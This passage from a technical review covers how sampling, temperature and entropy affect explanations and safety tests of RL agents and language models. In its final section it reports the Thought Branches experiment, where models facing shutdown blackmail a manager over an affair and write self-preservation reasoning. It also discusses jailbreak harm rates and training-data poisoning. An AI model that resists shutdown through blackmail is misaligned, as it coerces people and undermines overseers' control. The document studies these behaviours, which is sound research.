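where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for action $a$ and $T(s,a,s')$ is the environment's probability of responding with $s'$. In one of their examples, the agent moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, so the combined probability is 0.06. A program called Storm then computes the chance of eventually reaching, say, a collision.

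They compared this with a cheaper method that follows only the most probable action in each state.

| Game and event | Most probable action only | All actions | States built (greedy / all) | Time in seconds (greedy / all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 / 496 | 2.5 / 11 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 / 15,625 | 1.5 / 1,325 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 / 40,960 | 146 / 1,313 |

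In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. The greedy version of the trained agent, which always takes the most probable action, never collides, but the version that samples its actions is certain to collide eventually. An explanation of only the most probable actions would wrongly suggest that the sampling agent is safe. However, the result counts a collision at any time, so even a small chance of collision at each stage could add up to certainty, and we can't tell from it how soon the agent collides.

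In the other two games, the greedy and sampled figures agree to the precision reported, so someone who knew only the greedy figures would not have been misled. But the greedy figures alone don't distinguish these games from Crazy Climber. Gross and Spieker had to run the full check to find out whether the figures agreed, and in Avoidance it took almost 900 times as long.

The method works for a network of any size because it only queries the policy. It requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory, and the number of states limits it to small problems. In every game, the model built by following the trained policy with sampled actions had as many states as the model of the whole environment, but about 30 to 40% fewer transitions.

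### Bounds for continuous states

A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so nobody can check every state one by one. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group nearby states into regions. For each region, they calculate the highest and lowest logit the network can give each action, and convert these into a range for the action's probability. If the range is too wide, they split the region and repeat the calculation. They then work out the highest failure probability compatible with all the ranges.

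The result is an upper bound because the test environments respond predictably to each action. Once the starting state is fixed, all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, small range of starting states | 20 | 0 |
| Keep a ball bouncing, large range of starting states | 20 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Avoid running into the car in front | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 |
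| Keep a pendulum upright | 6 | 0.057 |

Where the table gives a range, the bounds come from different settings of the method applied to the same task. For the car, the bound of 0.62 took 29 minutes and used coarse regions, while the bound of 0.031 took 152 minutes. They differ only because one calculation was more precise. The true probability for the car is at most 0.031 and could be much lower. Unlike a greedy check, these bounds account for rare actions, but they cover only short horizons. Within a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker typically could not check more steps than the table shows.

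### When the greedy agent is the worse one

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows that greedy behaviour can be far worse than sampled behaviour, even though the greedy climber was the safe one. Keshari trained 48 agents on eight games from ProcGen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically, and tested each agent on unfamiliar levels, both by sampling its actions and by always taking the most probable one. The baseline was a player that pressed buttons at random.

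| Game | Sampled | Greedy | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| Starpilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |

In Miner, the sampled agents scored about five times as much as random play, while the greedy versions of the same networks scored less than random play in all six cases. In Fruitbot, the greedy versions did better than the sampled agents, and in Starpilot the difference was within the noise. So no general correction can convert between sampled and greedy scores.

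Keshari's main hypothesis for the poor greedy scores is that an agent without randomness can repeat the same failing moves indefinitely, whereas an agent that samples its actions eventually breaks out. Another possible explanation is that several of ProcGen's 15 actions do the same thing. If three identical "left" actions have a probability of 0.2 each and standing still has 0.4, the greedy agent stands still even though the policy goes left 60% of the time. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. In Miner this changed the type of action chosen on 38% of steps, but the agents still scored below random play, which favours the first explanation without proving it.

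Splitting probability among equivalent actions also causes a problem for explanations. Attributing one of the three "left" actions accounts for only a third of the agent's tendency to go left, so it makes sense to add up the probabilities of equivalent actions first.

The agents were trained only briefly, and most scored well below what standard training achieves. Better agents may have more concentrated distributions, which would make the two versions more similar. Still, Keshari trained 12 Heist agents for longer, six with each of two network designs, and the greedy agents scored below random play on average with both designs.

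Researchers don't always state which version they tested. Keshari examined the published code of 12 ProcGen projects, 11 of which test agents on unfamiliar levels. All 11 sample actions for the kind of agent studied here, and in nine of them the code that runs the test doesn't explicitly specify sampling. An explanation of such an agent's greedy action therefore describes a different policy from the one this code evaluates.

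### Deploying the mean

The mean or mode is the right action to explain if the agent actually takes it, as it does when designers switch off the noise after training. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice and explains that randomness often fails to meet the reliability, safety and traceability requirements of cars and industrial plants. Other methods learn a deterministic policy from the start and usually add noise only for exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can be efficient in robotics.

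With the noise off, the controller outputs 0 in both of the earlier states with a mean of 0, so they are equally safe. The car that used to swerve around the crate now drives into it, so an explanation of the mean is a correct warning. An explanation needs to be based on the same rule for choosing actions that the agent uses. An explanation of the deployed policy may therefore not account for an accident that happened during training, while the noise was on.

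Some training methods add noise to the network's parameters instead of its actions. They draw the noise once at the start of each run, and the agent then acts deterministically until the run ends. Within that run, the altered parameters and the agent's input fully determine each action. An analyst needs those altered parameters to explain the action, because the network with the average parameters may never have controlled the agent.

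Switching off the noise also changes how safe the agent is. Simsir and colleagues report costs from training runs and from 20 test runs at each checkpoint with exploration noise disabled, because the two "can differ appreciably in absolute cost". Removing the noise can make the agent safer or less safe. With a limit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a controller with a mean of 0.95 is unsafe 46% of the time with noise and never without it, while one with a mean of 1.05 is unsafe 54% of the time with noise and always without it.

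Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a limit on how large this difference can be. If $J_\sigma$ is the expected cost with noise of size σ and $J_D$ is the expected cost without it, then

$$|J_D-J_\sigma|\le L\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of values that make up an action, such as one per joint, and $L$ measures how quickly the expected cost can change as the actions change. With $L = 4$ and a single joint, a noise level of 0.5 allows a difference of up to 2, and a level of 0.1 allows up to 0.4. Reducing the noise before the end of training therefore makes the switch less risky.

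The guarantee requires the cost to change gradually with the action. In the example with the limit of 1, moving the action from 0.999 to 1.001 raises the cost from zero to its full amount, so no finite $L$ works and the formula gives no guarantee. The guarantee also requires the noise to have the same distribution in every state, which excludes policies that learn a separate standard deviation for each state.

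Expected costs are averages, so they can hide rare events just as a mean action can. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the field's standard definition of safety, a limit on expected total cost, and points out that this doesn't guarantee that every run stays below the limit. If the limit is 25, a policy whose cost is 0 in 95% of runs and 400 in the other 5% counts as safe, because its expected cost is 20.

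### When every available action is safe

Rare actions matter less if the designers have removed the dangerous ones. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fly a simulated four-rotor drone by choosing at each moment from a fixed set of controllers. They designed each controller to keep the drone within safe limits. They then tested the agent with different amounts of randomness, running 40 flights at each level.

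| How the agent chose a controller | Average peak pitch (radians) | Worst pitch (radians) | Average reward | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.170 | 0.314 | −1,873 | 27 |
| Random 10% of the time | 0.173 | 0.314 | −1,914 | 206 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.171 | 0.320 | −2,143 | 515 |
| Always random | 0.174 | 0.328 | −2,353 | 987 |

The drone never tilted forwards or backwards by more than 0.328 radians, or about 19 degrees, and no flight ended unsafely. Randomness made the drone fly less efficiently but hardly affected the worst tilt. In a system like this, a greedy summary misses much of the effect of randomness on performance but little of its effect on safety.

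Forty flights can't rule out rare failures, so the case for safety rests mainly on the design of the controllers. Tsai and colleagues analyze each controller separately in their mathematical argument, but switching rapidly between individually stable controllers can make a system unstable. The flights with random choices offer some reassurance about this risk, because the drone switched controllers at almost every one of the 1,000 time steps.

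### Whether people overlook the rare action

These studies show that a summary can leave out a dangerous action, but none tested whether people who see such a summary overlook the danger. The chess experiment by Puri and colleagues came closer, but its players were looking for the best move, not a rare bad one. A direct test could be to show people the two states with a mean of 0, explain the mean to one group and the probability of an unsafe action to another, and ask both groups in which state they would let the controller run unsupervised.

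## How do temperature and entropy change what needs explaining?

Dividing every logit by the same temperature never changes their order, so an agent's most probable action is the same at every temperature. A greedy summary of the agent on the shared drive would show archiving at any setting. The chance of a deletion, however, varies enormously:

| Temperature | Archive | Ask | Delete | How often it deletes | Entropy |
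|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0000008 | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.0008 | 1 in 1,250 | 0.372 |
| 1.5 | 0.786 | 0.207 | 0.0074 | 1 in 135 | 0.552 |

The network, the folder and the logits are the same in all three rows. Attribution can help explain why the network gave deletion a logit of −3, but not why that logit led to a deletion once in 135 draws instead of once in 1.2 million. An investigator has to look at the sampler's settings to explain that difference.

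The size of the effect follows from the softmax formula. In the odds between two actions, the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_j/T}}=\left(e^{z_i-z_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

The part in parentheses is the odds at T = 1, and sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the agent is 1,097 times as likely to archive the folder as to delete it. At T = 0.5 it is 1.2 million times as likely (the power is 2), and at T = 1.5 it is 106 times as likely (the power is ⅔). Long odds change far more than short ones, so going from T = 1 to T = 1.5 makes asking 1.7 times as likely and deleting 9.2 times as likely.

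Temperature can affect the choice of action more than the input features do. At T = 1, the folder's date multiplies the odds of deleting rather than archiving by 7.4, while raising the temperature to 1.5 multiplies them by 10.3. An incident report that listed only the folder's features would omit the temperature, which had the larger effect.

### Which attributions survive a change of temperature

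The log-odds of action $i$ over action $j$ are $(z_i-z_j)/T$. Blanking out the date changes them by 4 at T = 0.5, by 2 at T = 1 and by 1.33 at T = 1.5. Every other feature's score is also divided by T, so the features keep their order, signs and shares of the total. The same is true of gradients, and of Shapley values if the analyst averages over the same states. An analyst can therefore calculate the scores once and rescale them for any temperature.

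Attributions of a probability don't have this property. Suppose the folder's size raises the logit for deleting from −3.1 to −3, and an out-of-office notice from the owner lowers the logit for asking from 3 to 2. Both make deletion more likely. The table shows how much the probability of deletion falls when we blank out either one.

| Temperature | Folder's size | Out-of-office notice |
|---|---|---|
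| 0.5 | 0.00000015 | 0.00000008 |
| 1 | 0.000076 | 0.00014 |
| 1.5 | 0.00047 | 0.0012 |

The size matters more at T = 0.5, and the notice matters more at the two higher temperatures. The notice lowers the probability of asking, and some of that probability shifts to deletion. At T = 0.5 it can shift little, because asking would have a probability of only 12% even without the notice, compared with 27% at T = 1. For the log-odds between deleting and asking, the notice scores ten times as high as the size at every temperature.

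Temperature also changes how important a single feature looks. At T = 0.5, the date multiplies the odds of deletion by 55 but causes less than one extra deletion per million such folders. At T = 1.5, it multiplies the odds by only 3.8 but causes about 5,400 extra deletions per million.

### When truncation makes an action impossible

With top-k truncation at k = 2, deletion has zero probability at all three temperatures, so its log-probability is undefined. Software may return an error or minus infinity, and subtracting minus infinity from itself gives no value for the effect of blanking out the date. If the target is the probability, the date scores zero, which is correct for this sampler but does not show that only the cut-off prevents deletions.

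The logit is still available, so an analyst can instead explain how far the action is from the cut-off. Deletion's logit is 5 below the logit for asking, and a feature would have to close that gap to bring deletion into the top two.

With top-p, a small change in temperature can make an impossible action possible. Suppose p = 0.999 and the sampler applies the temperature first. At T = 1, archiving and asking have a combined probability of 0.9992, which exceeds p, so the sampler excludes deletion. At T = 1.5, their combined probability is only 0.9926, so the sampler keeps deletion at its full probability of 0.0074. The probability of deletion jumps from zero to 0.001 at a temperature of about 1.03.

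### What entropy reveals and hides

As entropy rises, the action depends more on the random draw. When entropy is close to zero, almost any random number would have produced the same action, so the input and the network account for it almost entirely.

Entropy doesn't depend on which action has which probability. If we swapped the probabilities of asking and deleting at T = 1, the agent would delete 12% of such folders, but the entropy would still be 0.372 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). In the original example, deletion contributes only 0.006 nats of that total, so a feature can greatly change the probability of deletion while barely changing the entropy. The date, for example, makes deletion about seven times as likely but raises the entropy by only 0.005 nats. The out-of-office notice also makes deletion more likely, but it lowers the entropy by 0.216 nats.

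This matters if someone uses entropy to choose decisions for human review. This resembles active learning, in which people label the examples whose predictions are least certain. Ranking the following three folders by entropy would put them in the wrong order.

| Folder | Archive | Ask | Delete | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.499999 | 0.000001 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.0008 | 0.372 |
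| C | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.135 |

A reviewer who starts with the highest-entropy decision would begin with the folder the agent is least likely to delete. If the harmful actions are known, ranking decisions by the probability of those actions is better. Entropy is more useful when nobody can list the harmful actions in advance.

### Attributing the uncertainty itself

Entropy can also be the target of an explanation. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example of why this might be useful. An outcome is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Ordinary Shapley values explain the mean, so they attribute everything to X and nothing to Z, even though Z alone determines how uncertain the outcome is.

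Watson and colleagues' method replaces the mean with the entropy. In one version, the contributions add up to the entropy in this case minus the average entropy over all cases. In the example, X then gets zero and Z gets ln Z + 1, which is 0.89 when Z is 0.9 and −1.30 when Z is 0.1. They designed the method for predictions, but a policy is also a probability distribution, so the same calculation applies.

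The analyst has to decide how to handle missing features when computing entropy. Suppose an agent always archives folders with a "keep" label and always deletes those without one, and half of all folders have the label. If the label is hidden, the analyst can mix the two action distributions and take the entropy of the result, which is 0.693, or take the entropy for each kind of folder and average them, which gives 0. Watson and colleagues define both versions and show that they differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average is more suitable for a question about sampling, because the label fully determines this agent's action and the 0.693 reflects only the analyst's ignorance of the label.

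For a Gaussian policy, attributing the entropy means attributing the logarithm of the standard deviation. The wet-road sensor that raised the standard deviation of the steering distribution from 0.1 to 0.5 would score ln 5, or 1.61. It would get the same score whether the safety limit was two standard deviations away or twenty, so the score doesn't measure risk.

Agents and language models make sequences of choices that can depend on each other. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) separate three quantities to explain: the entropy of each output on its own, the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the entropy of the whole sequence. They prove that a feature's contribution to the entropy of the whole sequence is the sum of its contributions to the entropy of each output given the earlier ones.

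Suppose the agent handles two similar folders, independently archiving or deleting each with probability 0.5. Adding an instruction to treat similar folders alike makes it repeat its first choice. Each decision alone still has an entropy of 0.693, so explaining the decisions separately gives the instruction a score of zero. But the instruction reduces the entropy of the second choice given the first from 0.693 to 0, and raises the chance of deleting both folders from 25% to 50%. Koenen and colleagues tested their method on forecasting models, not on agents or language models.

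### Greedy tests of language models

Safety tests of language models have often used greedy decoding because it is easy to reproduce, but products built on these models usually sample. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured what such tests miss. They drew 1,024 answers per request for 100 harmful requests, using three small models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B), and scored each answer for toxicity with a classifier. In the example they plot for each model, the sampled answers had a higher average score than the greedy answer. Across all the requests, greedy decoding generally made the models look robust when sampling showed they were not.

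They also tested unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. One version of Llama 2 had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers leaked nothing from them, but some of its sampled answers were still correct. In another test, with two simple unlearning methods, greedy decoding gave the right average leakage and missed only how much leakage varied between answers.

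Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, extended this to repeated attempts. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. They drew 200 answers per question and averaged over all possible subsets of size k, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once. If c of n answers reveal the information, the estimated chance that at least one of k does so is

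$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The table shows results for a small Llama model answering questions about fictional authors, with its answers sampled at T = 1 without truncation. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Version of the model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
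| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The model in the second row never saw the facts, so it can't leak them, yet it scored 0.622 with 128 answers, presumably through lucky guesses and errors by the judge. Similarly, in a test on news articles, a model that had not been trained on an article about bus route 666 to Hel in Poland still produced the route's correct new number, 669, among 64 samples. Only the gap between NPO's score of 0.745 and the 0.622 is therefore evidence of leakage. RULE scored far below the model that never saw the facts, which suggests that RULE has learned to avoid correct answers as well as to forget the facts.

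Temperature mattered less than truncation in these tests. With p = 0.2, leakage hardly grew with the number of answers even at T = 1, but with p = 1 it grew even at T = 0.2. This is because truncation can remove revealing tokens that a low temperature only makes rarer. For example, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and a revealing one has 0.3, top-p with p = 0.2 keeps only the most likely token, which makes the choice greedy. At T = 0.2 without truncation, the odds in favor of the most likely token rise from 2 to 1 to 32 to 1, so the revealing token still comes up about 3% of the time. One revealing token can be enough to leak the secret. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that when one appears early, the model becomes much more confident about the rest of the secret.

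### Does a higher temperature make models more harmful?

Temperature may not change the average behaviour that needs explaining. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampler configurations, and sampled 49 answers to each prompt under each configuration. The share of harmful answers stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature.

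A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose a model at a low temperature always gives a harmful answer to 20 of 100 prompts and never to the other 80. At a higher temperature, it gives a harmful answer to each prompt 20% of the time. The average rate of harmful answers is 20% in both cases, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 samples rises from 20% to almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The chance of a harmful answer fell for many prompts, while more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it.

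We would expect this from a softmax, because a higher temperature pulls all probabilities closer together. The harmful action therefore becomes more likely if it is improbable and less likely if it is the most probable one. If the network had given deletion the highest logit, 4, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 would have lowered its probability from 0.98 to 0.79.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how often a model is inconsistent about refusing the same request. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, repeating each request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the label differed between seeds.

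| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

Greedy decoding should give the same answer with every seed, so the figures at T = 0 need a different explanation. Rounding is part of it, and Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of the requests. The judge also sampled its labels, at a temperature of 1. It gave inconsistent labels for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical. The judge must also cause some of the flips at higher temperatures.

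A flip isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may only be a change from a refusal to partial help. When Larsen pooled all temperatures, 24.9% of requests flipped, or 11.4% if partial help counted as a refusal. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1 (3.0%), perhaps because the answers became less coherent. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. The study covers only small models, five seeds and direct requests without jailbreaks, and no person checked the labels.

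The scoring method can matter as much as the sampling. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 50 harmful requests, each answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. Three automatic methods gave figures of 100%, 80% and 50%. The method that gave 100% counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, including nonsense.

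Tests with greedy decoding don't always understate a problem. *PoisonForge* (2026) used poisoned training data to teach three models an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour appeared in 38.4% of cases with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling, and the 16 versions of the attack ranked almost the same either way. This is probably because the training, where it worked, made the unwanted answer the most probable one. Greedy decoding finds such behaviour easily, but it misses harmful answers that are possible without being the most likely.

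### Low temperature as a remedy

At T = 0.5, the agent on the shared drive deletes about a thousandth as many of these folders as at T = 1. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for deployments where safety is critical, and the flip rates support this as a way to make refusals consistent. But lowering the temperature doesn't change the network's preferences, so the risk returns as soon as someone raises it again, which anyone can do if the model's weights are public.

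A low temperature also makes an agent repeat the same mistakes. If deleting a folder is a mistake but has the highest logit, a greedy agent deletes it every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* similarly argues that under deterministic decoding, an exploit works reliably once someone has found it.

The most serious problem arises when the test and the product use different temperatures. In 10,000 runs at T = 0.5, testers would expect 0.008 deletions and would almost certainly see none, while the same number of runs at T = 1 would produce about eight. The test at T = 0.5 would therefore be badly misleading for a product that runs at T = 1, though accurate for one that runs at T = 0.5. The number of uses also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that harmful outputs too rare to worry about in a test would still occur at the scale of deployment.

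Lowering the temperature also makes all answers less varied, including harmless ones. Scholten and colleagues tried to avoid this by training the model to have low entropy only on the topics it should forget, and slightly higher entropy elsewhere. They also had the sampler switch to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens exceeded a threshold. In their tests, this reduced leakage under sampling without much loss of variety on other topics.

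The entropy training did less well when Reisizadeh and colleagues tested it on another model. Adding it to NPO raised the score for one answer from 0.206 to 0.246, and for 128 answers from 0.745 to 0.764. Low entropy only means that the probability is concentrated, which can be on the secret. They argue that unlearning should keep answers varied but ensure that the model never samples the sensitive ones.

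### When the sampler is at fault

A sampler can fail to do what its settings specify, as sometimes happened for users of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected how the system chose tokens on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

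A misconfigured performance optimisation caused the first token bug. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The other token bug was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results and could discard the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, although engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

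In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the system sometimes dropped a token at temperature 0. They traced the problem to some operations using 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, which could produce different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the bug in the approximate method. Errors then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

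The usual evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed something wrong.

In the shared drive example, a sampler that wrongly discarded archiving would choose between asking and deleting. The probability of deletion would rise from 0.0008 to 0.0067, while the logits stayed at 4, 2 and −3. Attribution would show nothing unusual, because it would explain the probabilities that the sampler should have used. With the bug that corrupted the probabilities themselves, an analyst who ran a clean copy of the model would see a low probability for a token to which the faulty system had assigned a high one.

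Entropy helps catch such faults. If the sampler works correctly, the average surprise of the actions it chooses should match the average entropy, after allowing for truncation. For this folder at T = 1, both should be about 0.37. If the sampler always discarded archiving, the average surprise would be 2.16, which would stand out after a handful of decisions. If it did so in only 1% of cases, the average would rise by just 0.02, and telling the fault from chance would take several thousand decisions.

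## What does one sampled chain of reasoning show about a model's decision?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of sampled tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so sampling one unlikely token early in the text can change the probabilities of all later tokens.

Suppose the agent on the shared drive now reasons before it acts. With probability 0.02, it writes "This looks like an automatic backup" and then deletes the folder with probability 0.6. Otherwise, it deletes the folder with probability 0.0008, as before. Overall, it deletes the folder in about 1.3% of runs (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.0008), and about 94% of these deletions follow the sentence about a backup.

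Before the agent began to write, the probability that it would delete the folder was only 1.3%. By the last step, deletion was the most probable action, so an investigator who looked only at that step might conclude that the agent is strongly inclined to delete such folders. The deletion was unlikely mainly because the agent was unlikely to write the earlier sentence about the backup. The rest of its reasoning may contain sensible arguments for deleting a backup, but they don't explain why the agent thought the folder was one.

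### Resampling the rest of the text

To find such turning points, researchers use resampling, which means running the model again from chosen points in the same text:

1. Take one complete chain of reasoning, called the base trace.
2. Cut it just before a sentence and let the model write many new continuations.
3. Cut it just after the same sentence and do this again.
4. Record how each continuation ends, and compare the two sets of outcomes.

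In the example, about one of 100 continuations sampled from just before the sentence about the backup would include a deletion, compared with about 60 of 100 sampled from just after it. Each continuation uses fresh noise, so the comparison does not reproduce the original draw.

The probability of deletion before a sentence is the average of its probabilities after each sentence the model might write next. If one possible sentence raises the probability, others must lower it. Here, any other sentence lowers it from 1.3% to 0.08%.

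### Tokens where the outcome forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token instead of every sentence. They gave GPT-3.5 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used the greedy answer as the base trace. At each position, they considered up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each. They then combined the results into one distribution of final answers per position,

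$$o_t=\sum_w p(x_t=w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

where $p(x_t=w\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $w$ after the preceding text, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers if the model writes $w$. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome.

The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney, which was also the model's most likely answer until it had to name an actress born on 19 June 1972. It wrote "Mia Sara", who was born in 1967, and after that nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. In a physics problem, the fork was at a digit that had a 54% chance of being 9 and a 29% chance of being 8. Other forks were at tokens that look unimportant. In one arithmetic problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

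A chain of reasoning need not contain a single decisive token. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers when the task was to join the last letters of several names, 43% for a general set of exam questions, 7% for short stories, and 0% for a puzzle about coin flips.

Small samples can also produce false forks. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 continuations per option for two questions and found that the share of each answer changed smoothly along the text, apart from a few sudden jumps. The many smaller jumps in analyses with fewer continuations were mostly sampling noise. Halving this noise takes four times as many continuations. Averaging over neighbouring positions also reduces it, and with 30 continuations this worked as well as having about three times as many. However, averaging gave slightly worse estimates than the raw data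 around the largest forks, which matter most to an investigator. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters.

Both studies started from greedy text and ignored tokens with a probability below 5%. The same procedure could easily miss the remark about the backup in the case of the agent on the shared drive. Someone investigating a deletion should therefore use the text that led to it as the base trace.

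### Does the stated reason affect the decision?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) uses resampling to test whether the reasons models write down influence what they do. In the main experiment, a model acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that a manager will shut it down within minutes and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

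The researchers tested four reasoning models. For each model, they collected 20 base traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Other language models sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, finding leverage or self-preservation.

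Their basic measure of a sentence's importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $p(A_{S_i})$ is the distribution of outcomes when sentence $S_i$ stays in place, and $p(A'_{S_i})$ is the distribution when the model replaces it with a different sentence, $T_i$. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean roughly the same thing. A separate program judges this by converting both sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring their similarity. If we sort outcomes only into blackmail and no blackmail, and the blackmail rate is 90% with the sentence and 60% when it is replaced, the importance is 0.31.

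This measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. One difficulty is that models often restore what the researchers remove. If they remove "My primary goal is survival", the model may write "I must prevent the wipe" a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, which is how many rounds of resampling a sentence's content survives. In each round, they generate a new continuation and find the sentence in it most similar to the original. If it is similar enough, they resample from that sentence, and otherwise they stop. Statements about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

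A stricter measure keeps only the continuations in which the content never comes back:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\,T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Self-preservation statements scored about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate is near 50%, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about four percentage points. Two batches of 100 continuations drawn from the same 50–50 distribution would differ by 0.01 on average, so scores this low are hard to tell from zero. Adding self-preservation statements to the reasoning also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, scored higher.

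Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are closer to justifications after the fact than to causes, though they don't regard the result as definitive. One reason for caution is that the emails about the shutdown remain in the input, so removing "My primary goal is survival" doesn't remove the threat to Alex. The experiment shows that the sentence adds little to what the model has already read. Testing whether the threat itself matters would require changing the emails.

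The high scores for planning come partly from how the stricter measure works. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without planning it, so discarding every continuation that contains a similar plan leaves mostly continuations without blackmail. Planning would then score highly even if no single planning sentence had much influence. The same filter would tend to raise the score of self-preservation statements if they usually accompanied blackmail, which makes their low score more convincing.

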